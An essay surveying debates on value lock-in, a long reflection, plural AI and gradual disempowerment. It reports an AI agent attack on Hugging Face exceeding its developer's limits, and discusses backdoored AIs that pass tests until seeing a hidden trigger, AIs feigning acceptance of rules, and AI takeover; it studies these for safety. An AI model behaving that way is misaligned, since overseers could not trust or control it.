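MacAskill adds ways for people to preserve their values without a constitution. If Stalin had been able to upload his mind in the 1950s, or train an AI to imitate him closely, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Medical treatments that stopped ageing would also let rulers stay in power, though without copying them.

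People could also choose the values of those who come after them. Most new minds will probably be AI systems, whose values their designers will choose, and parents might eventually choose their children's preferences too. A dictator who could choose a whole population's preferences would not need secret police, because nobody would want to rebel. Even without a dictator, parents who gave their children their own moral views in this way could slow moral progress. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better ideas replace them, and the same may be true of morality.

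People might alter their own minds too. Today we can change our beliefs only clumsily, for example by choosing new friends or reading different newspapers. With precise control, a believer could make it impossible to lose faith, and a party member could prove loyalty by becoming unable to support anyone else. Some of these changes would remove the desire to reverse them. For example, a person who chose both to obey a teacher and to keep wanting to obey would have no reason to undo the choice. If a ruler who never died made such a change, it could affect everyone else for as long as the ruler held power.

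Near technological maturity, there would be fewer new inventions to upset these arrangements, and AI advisers could warn rulers about mistakes that would once have made them lose power. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always stops with the ball in one slot. The comparison shows that constant change so far doesn't rule out stability later, though it doesn't establish that history has a stable end state.

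### How ten years could become for ever

Rulers would not need all this technology at the start. They might acquire it through a process MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". In his example, the leaders of a world government are very likely to keep power for 10 years. They use those years to make it very likely that they will rule for another 20, and use the 20 to secure a further 40. Short-term control could become permanent this way, and the point of no return might come long before anyone knew how to build a permanent institution.

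The sequence works only if the risk of losing power falls quickly enough. Suppose the leaders have a 5 percent chance of losing power in the first 10 years. The table compares a risk that stays at 5 percent in each later period with one that halves each period.

| Periods completed | Total years | Chance of survival if the risk stays at 5% per period | Chance if the risk halves each period |
|---|---|---|---|
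| 1 | 10 | 95% | 95% |
| 3 | 70 | 86% | 91% |
| 10 | 10,230 | 60% | 90% |
| 17 | 1.3 million | 42% | 90% |

If a regime faces the same risk of falling in every period, it will eventually fall, although it could last an extremely long time first. If the risk instead halves each period, the regime has about a 90 percent chance of never falling.

Some evidence supports the first step. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz count 13 authoritarian leaders who extended their term limits between 1992 and 2009. All but one stayed for at least another decade or died in office. But there is no comparable evidence for the later steps, because death has so far limited how many extensions a ruler can use.

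Creeds, like rulers, may be able to last until technology can preserve them indefinitely. MacAskill suggests that the framers of the American constitution might turn out to have achieved something like this escape velocity. Their liberal values have survived in recognisable form for more than two centuries. If the United States won the race to superintelligence and built AI to enforce institutions based on those values, the framers would have shaped the far future without having any of this technology themselves.

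He estimates that events this century will reduce the expected variance in the value of the future by about a third. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. Suppose the future will be worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability, so the variance is 2,500. If one outcome became 79 percent likely by 2100, the variance would fall to about 1,660, a reduction of about a third. The expected reduction would also be a third if there were a one in three chance that this century settled which outcome occurs, and the odds otherwise stayed even.

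The estimate is MacAskill's judgement and isn't derived from data. It also covers much more than a ruling group fixing its values. Human extinction and AI takeover account for less than half of the reduction, and how people divide up space is one of the other causes.

### Can an AI keep learning without changing its values?

Robin Hanson's main objection is that living forever doesn't keep anyone's values the same. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), he points out that cities, clubs and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change. Software doesn't die either, but programmers keep altering what it does. He doubts that an AGI's values would be in a separate module that learning didn't change.

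Finnveden and colleagues accept that a ruling group's values might not stay fixed indefinitely. Human values seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, and an AI's may be too. If so, it would be hard to rule out a new experience changing them. Even an AI with a clearly stated goal would have to define that goal using concepts such as "person" or "democracy", whose meaning could change as the AI learned more.

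They reply that people's values change partly for reasons an AI need not share, such as hunger, ageing and social pressure. Evolution probably favoured minds that responded to these, but designers could leave such responses out of an AI. People also change their values when they hear new arguments, and it is much harder to remove that tendency from a system that has to think.

The institution could therefore let individual systems drift but stop the drift from spreading. To make an AI engineer, for example, supervisors would look for the smallest change that gave a trusted system the necessary skills, then test the result. While the engineer worked on a long project, copies that had spent much less time on the problem would have to approve each design. The institution would reset the engineer once the project ended. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a simpler version, in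 which a regime keeps replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies of one loyal model.

Some disloyal AIs could still pass these tests. One might behave well until it sees the prime factors of a particular huge number. Testers can't factor the number, so they can't produce this signal, but the AI can recognise it by multiplying the factors together. Finnveden and colleagues suggest extra supervision whenever a system receives an input that testers couldn't have generated, along with tools that read its internal computations. They note that a team at OpenAI understood a small part of one neural network in great detail, though only with a lot of work. Many AGIs working together might do this for a whole system.

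If all else failed, the institution could ban whatever caused the drift, including philosophical inquiry and even technological progress, so that its AI never faced a question the founders had not considered. This is the strongest reply to Hanson, but it means some regimes could keep their values only by giving up growth and discovery. A regime that stopped inventing too early might also never leave the Earth, which will become uninhabitable in one or two billion years.

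It also limits the claim that almost any values could last. If there are moral truths that every careful thinker would eventually find, institutions that kept doing philosophy might end up with similar values wherever they began. Only institutions that refused to think further could then preserve very different values.

### Who decides the cases nobody foresaw?

Even a detailed constitution will have to be applied to situations its drafters never imagined. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) explains that when people state their values as ordinary text, a phrase such as "Family Values" may express a developed view about child welfare or only show which side they are on. Whoever has the most cultural or political influence can then push the interpretation their way.

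A stored mind would help, because it could explain what the founders meant by the phrase. But it would have to learn about the new world before judging cases there. A copy of Madison would need to know what the internet was before ruling on online speech, and whoever explained the internet to it could influence the ruling.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest starting many copies of the original and giving them the same facts in different orders. The copies could also advise on how to brief one another. If they still disagreed, or if a less informed copy rejected what a better informed one wanted, the institution would know something had gone wrong. It could then choose an option that was safe but not the best.

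This would detect many kinds of manipulation, but it couldn't always distinguish drift from learning. If every copy of Madison changed his mind about voting rights after reading two centuries of history, the founders might disagree about whether that was betrayal or progress. The institution would need a rule about which changes to accept, and that rule would also need interpreting.

### What if every copy makes the same mistake?

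Majority votes work well when errors are independent. Identical minds have identical weaknesses, and an argument that misleads one may mislead them all.

Suppose each copy has a 1 percent chance of a random error in each important decision, and there is a 0.1 percent chance of an error that all copies share. A vote among 25 copies almost eliminates the random errors but doesn't reduce the shared ones. After 1,000 decisions, the chance that the institution has made at least one shared error is about 63 percent (1 − 0.999^1000).

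An error shared by the copies need not be fatal, because someone might notice it, and the institution could then reset the copies and avoid whatever had misled them. It could also use differently designed systems as judges, but systems different enough to have different weaknesses might also understand the founders' values differently. The most dangerous error would be one the founders made in the original, because every check compares later systems with the original and would therefore preserve the mistake.

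An institution could also become less competent while staying loyal to its values. In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson argues that large software systems, legal codes and empires tend to decay. As programmers add features and adapt a program to new hardware, its parts depend more on one another and it becomes harder to change. Eventually, people usually replace the whole program. He fears that a world government would decay in the same way, with no competitor to replace it.

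Much of this decay comes from adapting to change, so an institution that stayed the same in a stable world might avoid most of it. One that kept growing would sometimes have to rebuild itself, much as Emperor Justinian had Roman law simplified and reorganised. An AI institution could test a redesign far more thoroughly than Justinian could, but each redesign could still change its values.

### Would rulers want permanence?

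Some rulers might not try to fix their values. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz cite a study by Kristin McKie of leaders who reached the end of their last permitted term between 1975 and 2018. About a third tried to get round the limit, and about half of those failed. But the leaders most likely to gain control of the world may be less restrained than average.

Wanting to stay in power is also different from wanting one's values to stay fixed. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that perhaps almost nobody would choose to build an institution they could not later change. A dictator could leave the AI open to new orders, and might want something quite different after a few centuries.

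MacAskill expects people to entrench their values anyway, because keeping power helps them protect whatever they care about. A democrat, for example, might think it reckless to leave open the possibility of a future fascist government. He also points to a long history of attempts. A crusade that began in southern France in 1209 killed about 200,000 people to destroy Catharism, an unorthodox Christian sect, which had vanished from Europe by 1350. Other attempts soon failed. Mary I of England burned Protestants, but a few years later her successor, Elizabeth I, banned the Catholic Mass. Such cases are evidence that rulers often want to impose a creed, but much weaker evidence about whether they would want it to last for a million years.

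Finnveden and colleagues suggest a more ordinary motive, the rulers' own safety. If AI made technology and politics move far faster, people could live through many wars and changes of power within a few years. Rulers who only wanted to be safe for the rest of their lives would then have to build unusually stable institutions, and making those institutions last much longer might take little extra effort. Karnofsky adds that a society that opposes lock-in can change its mind at any time, but one that favours it for even a few years might make it permanent.

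### Would alignment be reliable enough?

All of these plans assume that people can build AI that reliably wants what they intend. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that force will not produce such AI. It claims that an AI capable of responding to reasons would treat rules imposed through training as outside constraints, and would pretend to accept them while looking for ways around them. The paper offers a philosophical argument rather than experimental evidence, and it assumes that the AI already has other values that the rules constrain. If training creates the AI's values, the AI may have no other values that would lead it to resist the rules.

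But current AI gives reasons for caution. Sleeper agents show that good behaviour in tests doesn't prove a system is loyal, and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows that even a leading developer can't yet reliably keep its systems within the limits it sets. These cases concern failures over days or months, and no AI has existed long enough to show whether its values would last a century.

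Finnveden and colleagues reply that lock-in requires only an easier version of alignment. Human-level AI would be enough, so nobody would have to control a superintelligence. A dominant institution could ban rival systems and spend decades studying its own, no matter how slow and expensive that made them. The AI's values wouldn't have to match the rulers' perfectly either. Rulers might prefer an AI that shared most of their values to a long line of human heirs who each changed those values a little.

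This is a good reply for an institution that already dominates the world. But a group racing for dominance would have to rely on its AI without first studying it for decades, and if the AI were disloyal, the group might never get the chance to. Finnveden and colleagues accept this, and they think failed alignment would likely lead to a world ruled by AI systems with values that nobody chose. Those systems might be able to copy and check their own values in much the same way, so unreliable alignment makes permanent human rule less likely without making the future any more open.

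## Would a world with no winner keep correcting its mistakes?

If no company or state ever gains a decisive strategic advantage, critics of a long reflection would expect the world to keep improving, because people living under one power can see how others live. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, quotes Caplan's warning that a global totalitarian state would have no outside world for comparison. Its science and economy could stagnate without falling behind anyone else's.

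People can also leave one power for a rival. A government whose errors drive out engineers and taxpayers loses their skills and tax revenue, whether or not it admits those errors.

Several powers can also try different policies at once. Suppose ten countries each have a 20 percent chance of finding a good answer to a new question. If their choices are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 89 percent (1 − 0.8^10), and the others can copy its answer. A world government would have to make its attempts one after another. But the ten countries lose much of this advantage if they all take the same advice, which could happen if they consult the same AI.

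### Three defences of plural AI

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, defend a plural approach to AI in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*. The quilt, an image they take from the philosopher Richard Rorty, represents a society of communities whose values will continue to differ. Courts, legislatures and habits of compromise hold that society together, and people can follow traffic laws or accept a judge's ruling without sharing one another's beliefs.

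They reject what they call the axiom of rational convergence, the assumption that rational people with enough time and information would eventually agree about ethics. A long reflection would need that assumption if it was meant to end in agreement, but not if it could end in compromise.

Leibo and colleagues make a four-part proposal for AI. Systems should take their context into account. For example, a joke that suits a comedy-writing assistant may be unacceptable from a technical support assistant. Communities should be able to adjust the systems they use, the systems should keep learning from feedback, and several overlapping authorities should govern them. The researchers also want institutions strong enough to stop any one community, company or AI from dominating the rest.

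Developers could adapt a single base model for all these uses, while its provider kept basic safety limits in place. That would make AI more varied for its users, but the provider would have some power over every community that relied on the model.

Leibo and colleagues don't forecast how fast AI will progress, but their scheme needs time because people have to notice bad behaviour, object to it and negotiate new rules. They ask what would happen if AI became powerful enough to manipulate or ignore this feedback, and answer that designers should build decentralised feedback that gets stronger under attack. They don't explain how to build it.

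In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations and laws adapt slowly however quickly the models improve. They would rather make society resilient than restrict AI to a few trusted actors, since restriction concentrates power.

METR's finding that AI has sped up research at Anthropic doesn't refute the view that AI will spread slowly through the rest of society. A lab can improve its models quickly while hospitals and ministries take years to use them. But slow adoption elsewhere wouldn't protect the world from a leader that used its own AI at once, for example to design weapons.

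Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, worries more about what people build than about how fast AI spreads. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he argues for speeding up technologies that protect people, such as secure software and clean indoor air, so that people don't have to rely on a central authority for safety. He can accept rapid progress as long as defences are in wide use before the attacks they are meant to stop. He has since discussed a temporary worldwide cut in computing power as a fallback.

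All three defences therefore become weaker if AI improves very fast in one place. Even if it doesn't, plurality could last while correction fails.

### Why nobody chose farming

Assadi calls a future evolutionary if competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Such a future isn't necessarily bad. Not all competition counts, because a society may set up markets or elections on purpose. A compromise that leaves everyone a little dissatisfied doesn't count either.

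Assadi's main historical example is the rise of farming. Farmers could get more food from a piece of land than hunter-gatherers could, so their populations grew larger and they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease. The writer Jared Diamond called farming the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody had chosen it.

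Competition between groups is a problem for Popper's method of trial and error, which needs someone who can reverse a decision. A farming village might have noticed that its children were sicker than those of its foraging neighbours. But if it had gone back to foraging, it would have been able to feed fewer people and might have lost its land to the next village.

Industry later transformed farming societies, so the results of competition haven't been permanent so far. Assadi describes two ways they could become permanent. If technology eventually stops changing, whatever practices are most competitive at that point may stay dominant indefinitely. Competition might also change what the competitors want, so that even someone who later gained the power to stop it would already have values shaped by it.

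Digital minds could change especially quickly, because people could copy and modify them. People would make more copies of the versions that worked hardest, and traits that didn't help them work might disappear. In an extreme case suggested by Bostrom, digital minds would stop being conscious because consciousness didn't make them more productive.

People today often make uncompetitive choices without being outcompeted. Assadi's example is that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. Religions and constitutions also last for centuries without obviously being the most competitive ones available.

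He gives two reasons why this freedom may be temporary. Most societies are now far richer than they need to be to survive, but wealth can't grow forever on fixed resources, and population growth could eventually use up the surplus. Technology also changes so fast that competition rarely has time to eliminate inferior practices before the best practice changes. These are good reasons not to extrapolate from the last two centuries, but they don't show that harsh competition will return.

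### What could stop competition from deciding?

Assadi thinks that a world government, strong coordination among several powers, or a strong advantage for defence could prevent an evolutionary future.

A world government could ban practices that give their users an advantage but that nobody wants to see spread. It would, however, have to last. One that broke up after a million years would have ruled for only a tiny part of the time that the Earth will remain habitable.

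Coordination can work without a government. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered spots. Each fisher drew a spot by lot and moved to the next one every day, so everyone got a turn at the best spots. The fishers enforced the system themselves. States also cooperated without a government above them when they restricted the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

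States find it harder to cooperate over power. Suppose two countries agree that the first would have a 60 percent chance of winning a war over some territory. They could avoid the war by giving the first country 60 percent of the land. But the extra land might make it stronger, and nothing would stop it from demanding more the next year.

One possible remedy is for each side to deposit a large sum that it forfeits if it breaks the treaty. Another is for the sides to jointly build robots that enforce the terms, but each side would have to trust a machine that its rival had helped to build. A programming contest in 2015 showed how hard that could be. Entrants had to write software that appeared to verify nuclear disarmament honestly but would accept fake warheads. The winning program altered how much of the data it analysed, so an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a real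 weapon.

Strong defence would let groups ignore their competitors without being conquered. Some people in the Andaman Islands still live by hunting and gathering, partly because, until modern times, farmers had no ships that could reach them.

Assadi turns the three conditions into a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither of the others).

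Someone who puts each of these at 50 percent gets at least 12.5 percent. Adding a 20 percent chance that extinction or an AI takeover comes first lowers the bound to 10 percent. Without that adjustment, lowering the bound to 1 percent would require about 78 percent confidence in each preventive. That confidence is harder to justify than it may sound, because each judgement after the first applies to a world where the earlier preventives have already failed. For example, powers that distrusted one another too much to form a government might also fail to coordinate.

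The bound rests on the premise that an evolutionary future is certain if all three conditions are absent. Some people doubt this because they think groups could compete successfully without giving up their values.

### Can patient actors copy the winning strategy?

Assadi traces this reply to Carl Shulman and Paul Christiano. Suppose one group wants to fill the universe with happy people and another wants to fill it with paperclips. Both need resources before they can do that, so the first group can copy whatever the second does to get them. It can work as hard, save as much and fight as well. The two groups differ only in what they do once they are safe from rivals.

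The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined this reply in a 2025 talk about whether goodness can compete. He distinguishes two problems that people often confuse. In an arms race, both sides would prefer fewer weapons and would rather spend the money elsewhere, so they have reason to make a deal, and he is optimistic that better technology will help them make one. The problem is harder when a rival's values themselves give it an advantage.

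His clearest example is a group of "locusts", which want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. On reaching a new galaxy, they might burn most of it to get to the next one 1 percent faster. Even the paperclip makers wouldn't want to do that, because they need the galaxy for paperclips. Nobody can bargain with the locusts to slow down, because they want nothing but growth.

The effect of a small disadvantage depends on how long the contest lasts. In a hypothetical example, a patient group and its rival start with equal resources, but the rival's grow 1 percent more each round.

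| Rounds | Rival's resources compared with the patient group's | Patient group's share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 times | 48% |
| 100 | 2.7 times | 27% |
| 500 | 145 times | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | about 21,000 times | 0.005% |

The patient group keeps more than a quarter of everything if strong defence ends the contest after 100 rounds, but almost nothing if the contest never ends. The reply therefore works best if the world eventually gets one of Assadi's preventives.

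Less exotic rivals could have a small advantage too. Some would lie and steal when the patient group wouldn't, or would have no fragile humans to protect. Others would care less about what their successors value, so they could copy themselves and experiment more freely. A group that insists on passing on its exact values must check every new AI system before relying on it.

But some of these differences might favour the patient group. People may prefer to trade with someone who keeps promises, and a rival that never stops to think may make serious errors. No one has good evidence about which effects would be larger among advanced AI systems. Carlsmith concludes only that the copying argument may well fail in important ways.

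He is also unsure how bad a world of locusts would be. They would need to be very intelligent to build spaceships and outwit one another, and they would be conscious if every sufficiently reflective mind is. But he finds it plausible that unlimited competition would be terrible, so he thinks the best futures would require some limits on it. Someone would have to stop locust-like values from arising or becoming powerful. That would require controlling other people's projects to a degree that defenders of open pluralism have good reason to fear.

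### What if strong defence freezes the map?

Strong defence would protect patient groups from locusts and conquerors, but it could also stop change that people need. According to MacAskill's Forethought essay, early claims to easily defended star systems could be permanent. Castles and trenches favoured defenders only until someone invented a way round them, and after the last major invention nobody would find new ways round a defence.

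How people first divided up the stars would then matter enormously. If whoever reached a star system first could keep it, most systems would go to whoever was most powerful when settlement began. An auction would favour whoever was richest at the time. A formal scheme might be fairer, but any mistake its designers made could also last. Owners could later trade or give systems away, but who ended up with what would still depend heavily on the initial division.

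People might have to decide this soon after an intelligence explosion. MacAskill estimates that the sun's total energy output over just minutes or hours would be enough to launch small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to all the star systems in the Milky Way and to other galaxies.

The powers in such a world could differ greatly and still be unable to correct their mistakes. A country that never dominated its neighbours could use AI to enforce a permanent constitution at home, and it would keep its share of power as long as nobody could invade. It would also lose one of the main reasons states have had to reform, the fear that a better-run rival would overtake and defeat them.

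Defences that keep out conquerors would also keep out anyone trying to rescue a population from its own government. The Khmer Rouge killed a large part of Cambodia's population after taking power in 1975, and their rule ended because Vietnam invaded and drove them from the capital in January 1979. If Cambodia had been impossible to invade, they might have ruled for much longer. But most invasions aren't rescues, and strong defences would also have saved many decent governments from conquest.

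Suppose 100 equal powers divide up the universe and ten of them are cruel. With perfect defence, a tenth of the universe stays cruel. If attack is easy and one power, chosen at random, conquers all the others, there is a 10 percent chance that the whole universe is cruel. The average loss is the same, but strong defence makes it certain and limited. Strong defence also looks better if cruel powers are more likely than others to win wars, but worse if decent powers would usually band together and win without it.

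Defenders of pluralism can reduce this tension by considering whom each defence protects. Encryption and clean air protect individuals and small communities, sometimes from their own governments. Weapons that make a star system impossible to invade protect whoever rules it. Most of Buterin's examples protect individuals and small communities, so building more defences like them would not necessarily make tyrants harder to remove.

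A right to leave would also help, because a tyrant who held territory might still lose the people in it. But outsiders couldn't enforce that right against a ruler they couldn't attack. They would have to secure it beforehand, perhaps as a condition of allocating star systems. Even then, it would do little for inhabitants whom the ruler had designed to be content.

### Losing influence without a coup

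Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose power even if nobody seized it and AI improved steadily. Companies and rulers would have less reason to serve people whose work AI could do.

Each step could look sensible to the person who takes it. A company replaces its staff with AI because its competitors have replaced theirs. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, like some governments funded by oil today. AI may also shape news and culture in ways that make it harder for citizens to organise.

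Making every AI obey its owner would not solve this, because the owner might be a company or ministry that no longer needs people. The team says that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

Critics reply that people could live well without working if they owned shares in AI companies or if governments taxed those companies and distributed the money. This would protect people's incomes, but shareholders rely on courts and police to enforce their rights. If those institutions no longer needed the public, those rights might protect shareholders less than they had expected.

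*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether handing decisions to AI would be bad. It argues that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that AI that shared their aims might handle difficult problems better and give them more effective control over events. Refusing to hand over decisions could then be the serious mistake. This is a good objection to treating every loss of direct human control as a catastrophe. But people could find out too late that the AI had misunderstood their aims, so it matters whether they can take the decisions back.

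The same post guesses that gradual disempowerment is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It also suggests that people might be able to respond to the problems as they emerge. A slow decline gives more warning than a coup, which may be too far advanced to stop by the time anyone notices it.

A warning helps only if people keep enough influence to act on it. Suppose the public's bargaining power falls by 5 percent a year and a major reform needs at least half the power the public has now. People would then have about 13 years to pass it. Democracies have passed large reforms in less time, but usually after agreeing that there was a problem. People whose incomes were rising might take a long time to agree.

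Another critic wanted more concrete scenarios of how coordination would fail. One member of the team was sympathetic and admitted that the paper doesn't fully explain how gradual disempowerment relates to an AI takeover, although a major reason for studying it was that it might make a takeover more likely.

Much of the dispute depends on whether problems that people can solve only by acting together become easier or harder when everyone gets smarter, a factual question that a member of the team raises in a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. If several small states in an arms race each had an AI diplomat, the diplomats might negotiate an end to the race. They might also each try to be the first to commit to threats, or fear that a complicated agreement would eventually leave their own side powerless.

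Assadi suggests that AI could help rivals prove what weapons they have without giving away secrets, but could also help them fake the proof. He thinks it is too early to be confident that future technology will favour honesty over deception.

### Do AI and its users reinforce each other's opinions?

People could also lose the ability to correct mistakes if they stop disagreeing. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies a possible feedback loop in which chatbots learn opinions from people, repeat them to other people, and then learn from those people in turn. The paper uses "lock-in" to mean that a belief becomes dominant and stays dominant, which is narrower than a change in the long-run future.

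In their mathematical model, one AI and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown number. The people keep making their own measurements, and each also gives the AI's opinion a weight of λ2. The AI gives each person's opinion a weight of λ1. A weight of 1 means trusting another's opinion as much as one's own. The people mistakenly treat the AI's opinion as independent evidence, although it is partly based on their own opinions.

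Suppose the AI becomes more confident by one unit. Each of the N − 1 people then becomes more confident by λ2, and when the AI learns from them all, its confidence rises by another (N − 1)λ1λ2 units. If this value is less than 1, the feedback fades and people's measurements lead them to the truth. If it is greater than 1, the feedback grows exponentially while new evidence accumulates only at a steady rate, so early errors outweigh the evidence. When Qiu and colleagues ran the model 15 times with a value of 1.1, the group settled on a false answer every time. With a value of 0.9, it moved towards the truth.

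They call the condition for lock-in relatively weak, because with 100 people the two weights need only be slightly more than 0.1 each. But they acknowledge that trust in each opinion tends to fall as a group gets larger. If the AI simply averages its users' opinions, λ1 is 1/(N − 1) and the condition becomes λ2 > 1. People would then have to trust the AI more than they trust themselves. Some users may do so on medical or legal questions, but this condition is much stronger than the 100-person example suggests.

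The researchers also used a language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, to simulate conversations among 100 people with different opinions and an expert authority. Each simulation concerned a question from a Reddit debate forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The model played both the people and the authority, but the authority formed its views by summarising theirs. In each round, the simulated people consulted the authority and revised their opinions. On all four questions tested, the group's opinions converged near one end of the scale.

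This shows that the loop can work in ordinary language, but it is weak evidence about people because the experimenters told the agents how much to trust the authority, gave them no new evidence from outside, and used one small model for every role.

Their real-world evidence comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through another website over a year. After removing conversations that looked automated, they extracted more than five million concepts and arranged them in a tree, with related ideas on nearby branches. They measured diversity by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts tended to be in the tree. Their main tests used the 2.5 percent of concepts most concerned with morality, politics or religion.

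Over the year, diversity on these subjects fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. Other influences usually change gradually, so a sudden change in the trend on the date the website switched to a newer version of a model might be due to that version. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards after all three switches that could be tested.

They then compared each of the most active 1 percent of users with themselves over time. All six measures suggested that new versions reduced diversity, but only two results were statistically significant, and the main measure narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07).

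Qiu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. A new version might simply be better at some tasks, so people used it for those tasks more often. The messages also record only what people asked about, and someone could ask about fewer political subjects while holding the same opinions. A better test would randomly assign people to different chatbots and follow their beliefs. The researchers suggest doing this without an AI company's help, by using a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers.

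The model gives some support to plural AI. If the weights stay the same, an AI with a million users produces lock-in once λ1λ2 exceeds one in a million. If those users are split among 1,000 separate AIs, the product must exceed one in a thousand. Some groups might still become certain of something false, but they would probably make different errors, and people could notice the disagreement.

This works only if the AIs are independent. If developers train them on one another's answers, or build them all on the same base model, which Leibo and colleagues would allow, the separate loops could join into one. A world could then have many governments, companies and chatbots that all make the same mistake.

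## Would a coordinated deliberation prevent lock-in or cause it?

Competition may lead to a world that almost nobody wants, and a race may leave a single winner in control. Agreeing to slow down and deliberate seems the natural remedy. The critics' best objection is that this could be worse than the problem, because a body strong enough to make the whole world wait would also be strong enough to make its own rule permanent.

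### How a pause could last for ever

Hanson argues that a long reflection would need intrusive worldwide control, and that living under this control would change people's values. Generations who had known only a static world of debate would come to think it proper, and perhaps ideal. Humanity would act again only after reaching a strong consensus. If a small group could block that consensus, one that liked the static world could keep everyone in it for ever.

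The step about values is plausible, since technology changed very slowly for most of history and many political movements today want to slow or reverse change. This makes Hanson's conclusion more likely, because people who are comfortable with stasis have little reason to end it. Some defenders of the reflection instead use it against him, arguing that people wouldn't need remaking to live in a static world.

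The last step depends on the voting rule. Suppose ten blocs vote once a century on whether to end the reflection. Each bloc independently votes to end it with a 30 percent chance if the reflection has not yet achieved its purpose, and a 90 percent chance if it has.

| Votes needed to end it | Chance of ending too early within 10,000 years | Chance of ending at each vote once the work is done |
|---|---|---|
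| Six of ten | 99% | 99.8% |
| All ten | 0.06% | 35% |

Unanimity looks far better here, since the reflection would end about 300 years late on average but almost never early. But if one bloc has come to love the static world and always votes no, the reflection never ends. In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2026) fears the opposite failure, that people would stop too soon out of collective overconfidence. A rule that guards against either failure makes the other more likely.

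Part of the disagreement is about values, so better forecasts wouldn't settle it. Hanson has said he would prefer even an unregulated world of competing brain emulations to an eternal reflection. Some defenders of coordinated deliberation would choose the eternal reflection, because they think the emulation world would keep little of what people now care about.

### Would people think better if growth stopped?

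Larks, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a long pause could make people worse at the thinking it was meant to allow. Companies now lose money when they misjudge their customers, and governments may lose wars when they misjudge their enemies. If a pause removed these pressures, ideas would spread mainly because they were fun to believe, made the believer look good or shamed people who disagreed. Larks thinks universities already have this problem more than businesses do, because academics depend on their peers' opinions.

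An end to growth would also mean that people could gain only at one another's expense. They would then put more effort into politics and use moral arguments to defeat opponents, choosing their conclusions in advance. Larks's historical example is Japan, which shut out most of the world for over two centuries and, as far as Larks knows, produced no great advance as a result.

One isolated country is weak evidence about a world that had set out to deliberate. The pressures Larks values also reward success rather than moral insight, and slave-owning societies often traded and fought well. Still, practical work probably helps maintain habits of careful reasoning, which is a good reason to let growth continue during a reflection. MacAskill's account doesn't clearly forbid this, as Larks acknowledges, although staying out of space would eventually limit resources.

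Larks would go further and let people settle other galaxies while they reflect. The argument is much weaker for settling that far away, because early claims in space might be permanent and engineers can get plenty of practice closer to home.

### A ban on only a few things

Ord replied in the comments on Dai's essay that Hanson was attacking a straw man, because neither Ord nor MacAskill had suggested banning every new technology until the reflection was over. In Ord's account, only radical steps would wait, such as building superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy. People could meanwhile develop narrower and safer tools, and he mentions Wikipedia and theorem-proving software as models.

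He also doesn't want a formal structure for the reflection. Moral progress over the past 3,000 years came from a messy mixture of philosophy, politics, religion and civil society, and he thinks trying to organise it could get it stuck. Ideally, he would let the process run for thousands more years. Dai is less hopeful. He thinks humans are bad at philosophy, don't realise how bad they are, and care more about status than they admit. But he too hopes to continue the old process without giving anyone the power to derail it.

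Ord's reflection therefore looks much like open pluralism with a few prohibitions. It has no final vote that a minority could block. But somebody would still have to decide when a version of superintelligence was safe enough to build, and whoever could withhold permission would have a more limited form of the veto Hanson fears.

The prohibitions might also become more intrusive over time. Suppose that each year better algorithms halve the computing power needed to train a dangerous system. A system that takes 10^27 operations to train today would take about 10^21 after 20 years, and a single chip that performs 2 quadrillion operations a second could train it in less than a week. Inspectors would then have to search offices and homes instead of a few large data centres, or governments would have to restrict research on algorithms. Ord wants only the bare minimum of binding constraints, but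 that minimum may be far larger if the constraints have to last a millennium rather than a decade.

However, better defences could make some forbidden technologies safe to allow. Ord expects traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them. That is more likely to be true of a gradual decline in the quality of debate than of a secret superintelligence project.

### What must stay fixed to keep the rest open?

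MacAskill accepts that people would have to lock in certain institutions and ideas to prevent a more complete lock-in of values. He calls this the "lock-in paradox" in *What We Owe the Future* (quoted in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*). If people locked in nothing, the ideologies that produced the most military power and tried hardest to eliminate their rivals would eventually suppress the others.

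The rules he has in mind include protections for free speech, fairly free migration and perhaps international limits on each country's population. He compares the limits to antitrust law. Larks objects that antitrust law forbids unfair methods and doesn't generally stop a company from becoming a monopoly by making better products. A population limit would also conflict with free migration, since the United States and its allies might already be powerful enough to have to close their borders. People who expected a country to reach its limit would rush to get in first. If births pushed a country over the limit, it is hard to see how anyone could enforce it without atrocities.

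Hanson's objection is broader. He thinks competition might eventually make values converge, but that a central power able to restrain competition would make them converge much sooner. He complains that MacAskill never considers this risk.

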